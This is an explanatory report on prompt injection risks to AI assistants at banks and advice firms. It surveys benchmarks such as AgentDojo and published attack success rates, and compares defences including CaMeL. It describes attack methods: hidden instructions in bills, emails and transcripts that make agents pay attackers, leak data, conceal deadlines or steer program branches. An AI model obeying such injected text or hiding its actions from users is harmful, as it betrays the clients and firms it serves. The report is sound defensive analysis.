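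Banks have a financial motive as well as a security one for blocking every outside agent. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most interest, and Business Today reports that this could speed up the loss of the cheap deposits banks rely on. This doesn't make the banks' security concerns false.

### What read-only access changes

Many banks seem willing to compromise by letting agents see account information but not move money. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also favoured read-only access for banks that want limits. In a post on X responding to the Axios report, he wrote that most of the activity it described was "in no way cyberattacks", but called full access with a customer's login a different category of risk.

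What an agent can do with a bank account depends largely on how the customer connects it. According to Mother Jones, Meta's agent Muse links to bank accounts through Plaid, a service for sharing financial data. Customers either give Plaid their login details or grant access through the bank's own portal. If they use the portal, the bank can share balances and transactions but refuse payment orders. A password normally lets its holder do anything the customer can, so an agent that has one is kept read-only just by an instruction not to do anything else.

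If the bank itself makes the connection read-only, an agent can't use it to send money, whether the agent has misunderstood its user or obeyed an attacker. This prevents the most direct loss. But the agent may also be able to send email and open web pages, which the bank's limit doesn't cover. The transactions it reads are private data, and their payment descriptions are untrusted content. If the agent can also contact the outside world, it has all three capabilities that Willison warned about. A one-cent transfer could then, in principle, get it to send a customer's spending history to a stranger, though nobody has reported such an attack.

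Read-only access also doesn't stop an assistant from misleading its user, as Blue41 notes. The assistant in its test didn't need to be able to move money, because a customer who believes the request and enters their login details on an attacker's page gives the attacker the access the assistant lacked.

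## How often attacks succeed: the AgentDojo banking tests and later measurements

Most of the researchers who attacked Copilot, ZoomMate and the European bank's assistant wanted to show that an attack could work, and few counted how often it did. Firms also need to know the frequency, because an attack that works half the time calls for different precautions from one that works once in ten thousand tries. Researchers have measured attack success rates in simulated workplaces since 2024. Attacks on the best models now succeed much less often, but the rates vary so much from test to test that a buyer can learn little from any single figure.

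### A simulated bank account

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tests that researchers still use. It simulates four places where an agent might work: an office suite with email and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The bank has 11 tools, 16 tasks that a customer might set and nine goals that an attacker might have. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 of the 629 tests.

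In one pair, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test software fills the simulated account with made-up data and plants the attacker's text in something the agent has to read for the customer's task, such as the bill. The agent reads the bill and the planted text together, then decides which tools to call. When it has finished, ordinary software separately checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly and whether it sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

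AgentDojo produces three scores. Usefulness is the share of customer tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Usefulness under attack is the share of pairs of customer task and attack in which the agent completes the task with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attack achieves its goal. An agent that pays both the customer's bill and the attacker therefore fails the customer's task, even though the bill is paid. The task also fails if the agent detects a possible attack and stops before paying the bill, although the attack is then unsuccessful.

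The early results show why the scores should be read together. Command R+ completed only a quarter of its tasks without an attack, and it was mostly too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions either, so attacks succeeded in under 1% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks normally and 50% under attack, and the attack succeeded 48% of the time. In a separate comparison of four attack phrasings on GPT-4o, the weakest succeeded less than 4% of the time and the strongest 58%.

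Those models have since been superseded, but the test has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings. The original attacks have been public for two years, so developers have had time to train against them. A near-zero success rate for those attacks shows only that a new model resists old attacks.

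### Current figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed figures. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company reports that its models have "saturated most public benchmarks", meaning their scores are too high to show differences between them. It therefore used newer tests, some from Gray Swan, which specialises in red-teaming (attacking systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses).

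One of Gray Swan's tests uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

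Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on three kinds of work. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. "Probes" are software that checks tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

| Work | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
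|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The attacking program in the coding test was tuned against earlier models, which may partly explain Opus 5's good result.

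OpenAI publishes less detail. Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, the kind an adviser's assistant mostly faces. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Interpreting such a score requires knowing how many attempts each attacker had and which safeguards were running.

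*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives further figures, from a public red-teaming competition. The competition wasn't wholly independent, since the sponsors included some of the developers and several of the paper's authors work for them. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could try as often as they liked and could see the conversation their text would be inserted into. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. For Peter Hale's adviser, that could be the deadline for signing the sale agreement.

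Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has improved since then. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end of the range, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither outlet specifies the safeguards. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so a firm can download it and run it itself. That appeals to firms that want to keep client data on their own systems, but they would have to add any extra protection themselves.

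### Tests on financial agents

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on AI trading agents, running each attack ten times and averaging the results. Injected commands succeeded 14% of the time and false information 62%. Invented facts, the most effective kind of false information, succeeded 79% of the time.

A trading agent is supposed to act on news, so false news gives it no instruction to reject. Mrs Dunn's note-taker was in the same position when Colin said that his aunt accepted high risk. AgentDojo tests only whether a model carries out an attacker's task, so a model could get a perfect score and still write Colin's claim into the file note.

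Other financial tests are appearing. Compliance professionals and security researchers work together to design the attacks in *FinVault* (2026), some of which impersonate an authority or play on emotions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* includes long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. In November, PromptArmor advertised it as the only known benchmark on which attacks had succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker soon showed a 2.5% attack success rate against the same model.

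### Why the figures don't compare

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 can be given as 0.5%, 4.7% or 35%, depending on which attacks are used and what is counted. In the public competition, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, including those by beginners, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The 4.7% comes from another Gray Swan test that used only "very strong" attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45% when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

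The kind of work matters as much. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test with no safeguards. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor could accurately quote the coding result, but an adviser could not use it to judge the risk of an agent that clicks through a client record system.

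Safeguards can also hide a model's weakness. Without them, browsing attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either model. A firm that gets the model from one supplier and the surrounding software from another may not have auto mode. Developers also test against different attacks. VentureBeat, comparing developers' system cards, noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew about, on connections to other services, and gave the result as a robustness score, where higher is better.

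*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) raises a related objection, that a single success rate combines failures in different parts of a product. Suppose an email tells an agent to forward Hale's bank statements. The model might ignore the instruction, or it might try to obey and be stopped by other software. Both count as failed attacks. But in the second case the statements are safe only as long as the other software works, so the firm would want to know how often the model tried to obey.

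These rates don't predict how often real firms will suffer an attack. Dziemian and colleagues call theirs an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because a real attacker usually can't see the conversation or know exactly which tools the agent has. But their attackers couldn't react to the agent's answer and try again in the same conversation. A firm comparing two products would do better to run the same attacks on both, with each product set up the way the firm's advisers will use it.

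### One attempt in a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A hypothetical attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep the attacker's chance below 5%, the firm would need to reduce the success rate to about 0.05% per attempt. Anthropic once reported a 1% success rate for an attacker who adapted to its defences, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

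The formula assumes that each attempt is a fresh throw of the same dice. Published results allow a check.

| Model | One attempt | Further attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

(The attempts in the third column include the first. That Opus 4.5 also reached 63% is a coincidence.)

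The formula predicts too many successes because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of a firm's situations and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87% in the vulnerable half and zero in the other, or 43% overall. Anthropic's computer-use test is an extreme case, because its 0.54% success rate amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If those successes had been spread at random, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one.

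The formula also understates the firm's risk because attackers learn what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found one working email therefore has a better than 1% chance of success when reusing it. The same wording may also work elsewhere. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. If a thousand advisers use the same assistant, an email sent to all of them might fail everywhere or succeed in hundreds of mailboxes at once.

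Repeated attempts give the firm a chance to notice an attack. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works. But an attacker who practises on their own copy of the product won't appear in those logs.

### What training achieves

Developers train models to resist injection by collecting attacks that work and adjusting the model until it continues with the user's task instead. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. The card doesn't separate the effect of this training from other changes between the models, but training is the most likely explanation for most of the drop. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company automated the search for attacks with a model trained for the purpose.

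But more attacks don't necessarily make better training. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because the original model had failed them. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks, and the other failed 11.

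The test had only 40 tasks, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attribute this to the attack tool rewording a trick once it finds one, so the model sees thousands of versions of a few ideas. They built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

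So a vendor who boasts of training against a million attacks should be able to answer how many different kinds there were.

### What filters achieve

Filters also help, especially when layered. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2% of attacks succeeded with no defence. A content filter reduced this to 41.0%, clearer boundaries between instructions and data to 23.4%, and the full set of defences to 8.7%. The researchers were testing their own system. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly sophisticated, the kind a determined criminal would choose.

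A filter that blocks attacks can also stop the agent from doing its work. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that a detector cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 8%, but usefulness under attack fell from 50% to 21% because the detector raised too many false alarms and stopped the agent each time. More recently, in the experiment that Help Net Security covered, a filter called PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly more often than the best training did, but the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with the information the user needed. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that tests can create a "false sense of security" when they reward defences for this kind of blanket refusal.

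The layers may also share a weakness. Anthropic describes its probes and its action classifier as failing independently, since the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. If each missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But both layers might miss a request worded like routine business, as Microsoft's classifier and the bank's filters did, and then the share would be closer to one in ten.

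*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, could bypass published defences, including some that had reported attack success rates of zero.

### Ten thousand meetings

Attacks are rare in meetings, as in bank transfers, so most of a filter's alarms will be false. To use invented numbers, suppose a firm screens the transcripts of 10,000 client meetings, one of which contains an attack. If the filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of meetings without one, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

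The filter has a 95% chance of catching the attack. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,999 meetings, or about 100. The firm ends up with about 101 alarms, of which one is likely to be real.

If 25 advisers each held nine meetings a week, they would take about a year to reach 10,000, so there would be about two false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take roughly 17 hours a year, which is manageable. The greater danger is that the person checking them will dismiss a real alarm out of habit, just as an adviser might approve an agent's requests without reading them. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten a year, giving the checker more reason to take each one seriously.

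The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens to flagged transcripts. If the software discards them all, 100 honest clients lose their meeting notes. If it sends them to someone who wasn't in the meeting, that person might struggle to tell an attack from an odd remark, so the adviser is probably a better reviewer.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is plausible. *LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer defence for agents, and the defence stopped every attack in the paper's own collection. Its review rate was 0.89% and its block rate was 0.11%, for a total of 1%. The researchers added seven rules for sensitive resources in their test environments, such as wallet passwords. A wealth manager would have to write its own rules and might get worse results.

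The 95% detection rate is less certain than the false alarm rate. A firm can measure false alarms on its own meetings within a few weeks, but it has hardly any real attacks to test detection on, so it has to rely on the vendor's collection, which contains only attacks somebody has already thought of.

### Whether anyone can eliminate it

David C argued in December 2025, before the models with the lowest attack success rates existed, that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He based this on how language models work, which hasn't changed. Training only makes them less likely to follow an instruction in the wrong place. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and would rather they chose suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

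Developers have made progress. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and the figures support this for the Opus line. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made a stronger claim because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but it also noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

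Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the problem is solved. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none about one time in 20. The sample was also limited to what Anthropic's red-teamers thought of. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, writes that an outside firm measured a 0.00% success rate for attacks against auto mode in Anthropic's coding product, and that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

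Newer models are not always harder to attack. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than the later Opus 5 in both coding and browsing. A firm could therefore become easier to attack when its vendor upgrades the underlying model. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says attackers are also improving, using long passages resembling computer code that models mistake for genuine instructions.

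David C and the developers disagree less than the headlines suggest, because he is talking about a guarantee against prompt injection and they are mostly talking about attack success rates. Those rates could keep falling for years without amounting to a guarantee. A 2% chance of an attack succeeding within 15 expert attempts may be tolerable for an assistant that drafts meeting notes for an adviser to correct. It would be hard to defend for an agent that can move a client's money without approval. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

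## Limiting what a manipulated assistant can do: CaMeL and related designs

If some injections will succeed whatever the vendor does, a firm also needs to know what can happen after an attacker has fooled the model. Ordinary software can guarantee that some actions remain unavailable to the assistant.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for more limited agents that are still useful.

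Designs like these need a different kind of test. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into an agent's work in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, as if the injection had already worked. The outcome then depends mainly on the software around the model. This test is useful to request from a vendor because the result stays valid when somebody finds a more persuasive wording for the injection.

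### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a leading design of this kind. Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, and his colleagues published it in 2025. It builds on an idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, who wanted an assistant that could add the action items in an email to his to-do list, but wouldn't obey a stranger's email telling it to delete his messages. His answer was to use two models. A planner can use tools but never reads untrusted content, and a reader handles untrusted content but has no tools. (Researchers call them the privileged and quarantined models.)

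Suppose Peter Hale's adviser asks a CaMeL-style assistant to send Hale's accountant a list of the documents still missing from the sale file. Going by the description of CaMeL from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the assistant would work like this:

1. The planner receives the adviser's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: look up the accountant's address, fetch the sale file, have the reader list what is missing, and email the list.
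2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results under names such as "missing_documents". The planner can use those names in its program but never sees what they stand for.
3. When the program needs some text understood, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which returns its answer in a set form, such as a list of titles or an email address.
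4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each sensitive tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

If the sale file contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger, the model that reads the file may well follow it. But that model can only return a list, and the program has no line that forwards files.

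The tags help stop a subtler attack. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that uses the reader to find Bob's email address in a chat channel, then sends Bob a message. An attacker who can write in the channel might get the reader to return the attacker's address instead. The program would then send the message to the attacker, even though the program itself is exactly what the user wanted. The tag shows that the address came from the channel, so a policy can block the call.

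CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, ranks sources by how little the software should trust them. Text written into the program ranks lowest, followed by the user's own details, then output from outside tools, with the reader's output at the top. A value *z* computed from *x* and *y* takes the higher of their ranks:

rank(*z*) = max( rank(*x*), rank(*y*) ).

Adding a trusted number to an untrusted one therefore gives an untrusted total. One of the sample rules concerns payments:

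AG( send_money ⇒ ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) ).

AG means "at every point on every path through the program", so the rule forbids any payment in which the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Because the program exists before any tool runs, CaMeLoT can check it in advance and return it to the planner for repair if it breaks a rule. CaMeLoT can also enforce an order of events, which CaMeL's own policies can't express naturally because they apply to one call at a time. For example, a wealth manager could reject any program that changes a client's risk level before confirming the change with the client.

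### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls allowed by a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says an injection "can only make an answer wrong". Unlike an attack success rate, the guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

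How much protection comes from separating the planner from the reader depends on the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's 144 banking tests by what the attacker needed. In 97, the attack required an action that the customer's task gave the planner no reason to include, such as a payment when the customer had asked only for a summary of transactions. Separation is generally enough to defeat these attacks. In the other 47, the plan might already include the action the attacker needed. For example, if the customer has asked the agent to pay a bill, the attacker only has to change the account number, and stopping that requires a policy.

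The guarantee also assumes that the user asks for something specific. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the tool. An adviser who tells an assistant to "do whatever Hale asks in his email" would take the same risk.

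An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the program sends a completion notice when the client has signed and a reminder otherwise, a planted sentence might make the reader wrongly report that the client has signed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tags. Suppose a program first assumes that a client is rich, then changes this to "not rich" if the balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the answer as secret only if the program makes the change. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the answer still counts as public even though it reveals something about the balance. An email that the program sends only to rich clients would then reveal that the balance is high. The attacker can't ask the planner to write such a program, so for routine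 office work this gap probably matters less than a missing policy. But it shows that the tracking software needs the same scrutiny as any other security product.

A more practical problem arises when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator handled this instruction as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as instructions from its user and added the email to its plan.

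The proposed remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner never sees. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two channels. A firm could easily recreate the problem by buying a note-taker from one vendor that passes its summary as ordinary text to a client-record agent from another.

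### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's own AgentDojo evaluation recorded two successful injections, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers don't claim that it prevents this. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the quotation as a successful attack.

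Other researchers have since tested CaMeL and found that it fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL succeeded in 32 of the 48 runs with its policies switched off and 18 with them on. With the policies on, it resisted the attack in every run that finished. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

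All three papers present rival designs, so their researchers had less reason than CaMeL's developers to make it perform well. There were also so few banking tasks that the margin of error for the run with policies is about 27 percentage points either way. But three separate teams found that CaMeL made the agent much less useful, which makes sense because many tasks require the agent to use information from an untrusted source in a sensitive action. For example, a customer who asks an agent to pay an electricity bill wants it to use the account number on the bill, but a policy that stops the agent from paying an attacker's account number would block that one too.

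Newer designs try to recover some of these tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose planner can declare in advance that a particular untrusted value may be used in a particular way. It succeeded in 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both successful attacks targeted a task in which the agent had to make the payment described in a file, and both replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. When the researchers removed the planner's ability to make such exceptions, that attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

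Stronger models seem to lose less performance under these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on multi-step professional tasks and found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to document exactly what each tool returns.

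The same paper shows why benchmarks can't settle whether CaMeL is worth the loss of usefulness. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL would only have made it less useful. The researchers warn against concluding that CaMeL isn't worth using, because stronger attacks might have worked and a firm would in any case adopt CaMeL for its guarantee.

CaMeL is a poor fit for work that can't be planned in advance, so Kairos left it out of its open-ended tests. Kairos holds back some of an agent's actions instead of fixing the plan in advance. When there was no attack, an agent using Kairos completed 51.7% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

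Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to limit. The planner can't look at the screen, so it has to prepare for every window that might appear. Foerster and colleagues found that such plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. Policies are also difficult to write, because a click might open a file or delete it, depending on where it lands. A firm that wants enforceable limits should therefore prefer an assistant that connects to the client record system through defined functions, such as "set review date", to one that clicks through the screens.

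### Simpler restrictions

A firm can rule out some consequences of prompt injection without adopting all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's program-writing approach. The table adapts the other four to financial firms.

| Pattern | Example | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several fixed commands, such as opening a client's last statement, and never reads the result | Nothing through the statement, because the model doesn't read it |
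| Plan, then execute | The agent commits to reading today's calendar and emailing it to the office manager before it opens the calendar | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice | Get its own file misclassified |
| Context minimisation | Software turns a customer's question into a database search, then removes the question before the model writes a reply | Influence which search the software runs |

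These patterns can be combined, and the right choice depends on the job. Sorting invoices needs only a yes or no about each file, so map-reduce barely limits it. But map-reduce would be useless for Hale's adviser, who wants to know how the files relate to one another.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick way to spot a dangerous combination. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

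- it processes untrusted input
- it can access private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule draws on Willison's warning about three capabilities. His warning was about data theft, so the third capability was a way to send data out. In Meta's version, the third also includes making changes, so the rule covers an agent that can alter Mrs Dunn's address without contacting anyone outside the firm.

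Meta allows an agent to get around the limit by starting a new session with a fresh context. This could mislead an advice firm. If the note-taker summarises a call in one session and another agent updates the client record from that summary in the next, the summary carries Colin's words into the new session. That session starts clean only if nothing in it came from the transcript.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends putting least privilege into practice with short-lived credentials that cover one task, and an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It suggests judging an agent by the most serious thing it can complete before a person or another system has to make a decision. A note-taker that only drafts an email might show the adviser a bad draft, whereas one that also sends it can tell Mrs Dunn something false. This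 is advice to customers, so it isn't evidence that many firms work this way.

OpenAI also recommends placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A recipient list should therefore be in the software that sends the email, where the model can't bypass it. The list stops an injected instruction from making the assistant send Mrs Dunn's file to a stranger. The assistant could still be made to send Hale's sale price to Mrs Dunn, because she is on the list too. CaMeL's tags can prevent this because they record who may read each item. A firm without CaMeL could get much the same result by letting the assistant open only one client's file at a time.

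Meta suggests that an agent visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This blocks the usual trick of hiding stolen data in an address. A note-taking assistant can omit links and images altogether, which would also rule out leaks through approved domains like the one in EchoLeak.

### Mrs Dunn's meeting, redesigned

The steps after a client meeting are nearly always the same: write a file note, list the tasks, suggest changes to the record and draft an email. A programmer can therefore write them once, so the firm doesn't need a model to plan them, and nothing said in a meeting can add to them. The sketch below is for the call in which Colin spoke for his aunt.

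A single model, called the reader, receives the transcript and the firm's template. It has no tools and no access to the internet, a mailbox or client records, and it starts afresh for each meeting. The software identifies the client from the adviser's calendar entry, so a remark on the call can't redirect the note to another client's file.

The reader may only fill in a form with set fields. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects anything else, including links, images and invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use invisible characters to hide private data in an otherwise normal reply. The reader cites a line of the transcript for each statement in the note, and the software looks up the speaker's name and the time itself.

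The reader may propose changes to certain fields in a record but has no access to the record. The software compares each proposal with the current entry and handles it according to the damage a mistake could do.

| Item | What the reader may return | How the record changes |
|---|---|---|
| File note | Plain text with transcript lines | The adviser edits and approves it |
| Tasks | Task types from a fixed list, each with a short description | The adviser approves each one |
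| Next review | A date within the next 18 months | The adviser approves it after seeing the old date beside the new one |
| Address, phone or email | A flag that somebody mentioned a change | Staff call the client on the number already held and type in the new details |
| Risk level | A flag that somebody discussed it | The adviser goes through the firm's usual risk questions with the client |
| Bank details or authority to act | A flag | Staff check the documents |

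The software takes the email's recipient address from the client record as it stood before the meeting. The reader model's output has no field for a recipient. Colin receives a copy only if the record already lists him as allowed to have one.

The adviser decides separately on the note, each proposed change and the email, with no button to accept them all. For the email, the adviser sees the full text and the actual recipient. The most dangerous changes never appear as proposals, so the adviser can't approve them out of habit.

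OpenAI says a log should record at least who started the task and which agent ran it, the context and policy that applied, each action and its destination, the approvals, and the result. In this design, the log should also keep the reader's original form alongside the adviser's final version, and anything the software rejected. If the reader suddenly starts producing links, somebody may be testing the system. The log can refer to the transcript instead of copying it, so that Mrs Dunn's private remarks aren't stored in a second database.

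The saved note also needs a permanent label showing where its contents came from. The adviser has approved it only as a record of the call, so the assistant that prepares next year's review still shouldn't treat it as a safe source of instructions.

With this design, Colin can't get his aunt's statements sent to a new address by saying so on the call. The reader may flag the request, in which case somebody will phone her. If he tells the note-taker to email her file to him, the reader can't send it even if it tries. But he may still get "Client accepts high risk" into the note.

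### A false sentence involves no forbidden action

CaMeL, the patterns and the redesigned note-taker all restrict what happens as a result of untrusted content. They can't do the same for the summary, because it is supposed to depend on that content. Let *a*(*t*) be the actions that the software takes before anyone approves them, given a transcript *t*, and let *s*(*t*) be the summary. A designer can require that

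*a*(*t*) = *a*(*t*′) for any two transcripts *t* and *t*′,

so that nothing anyone says makes a difference to those actions. Security researchers call this property noninterference. Requiring the same of *s* would produce an identical note after every meeting.

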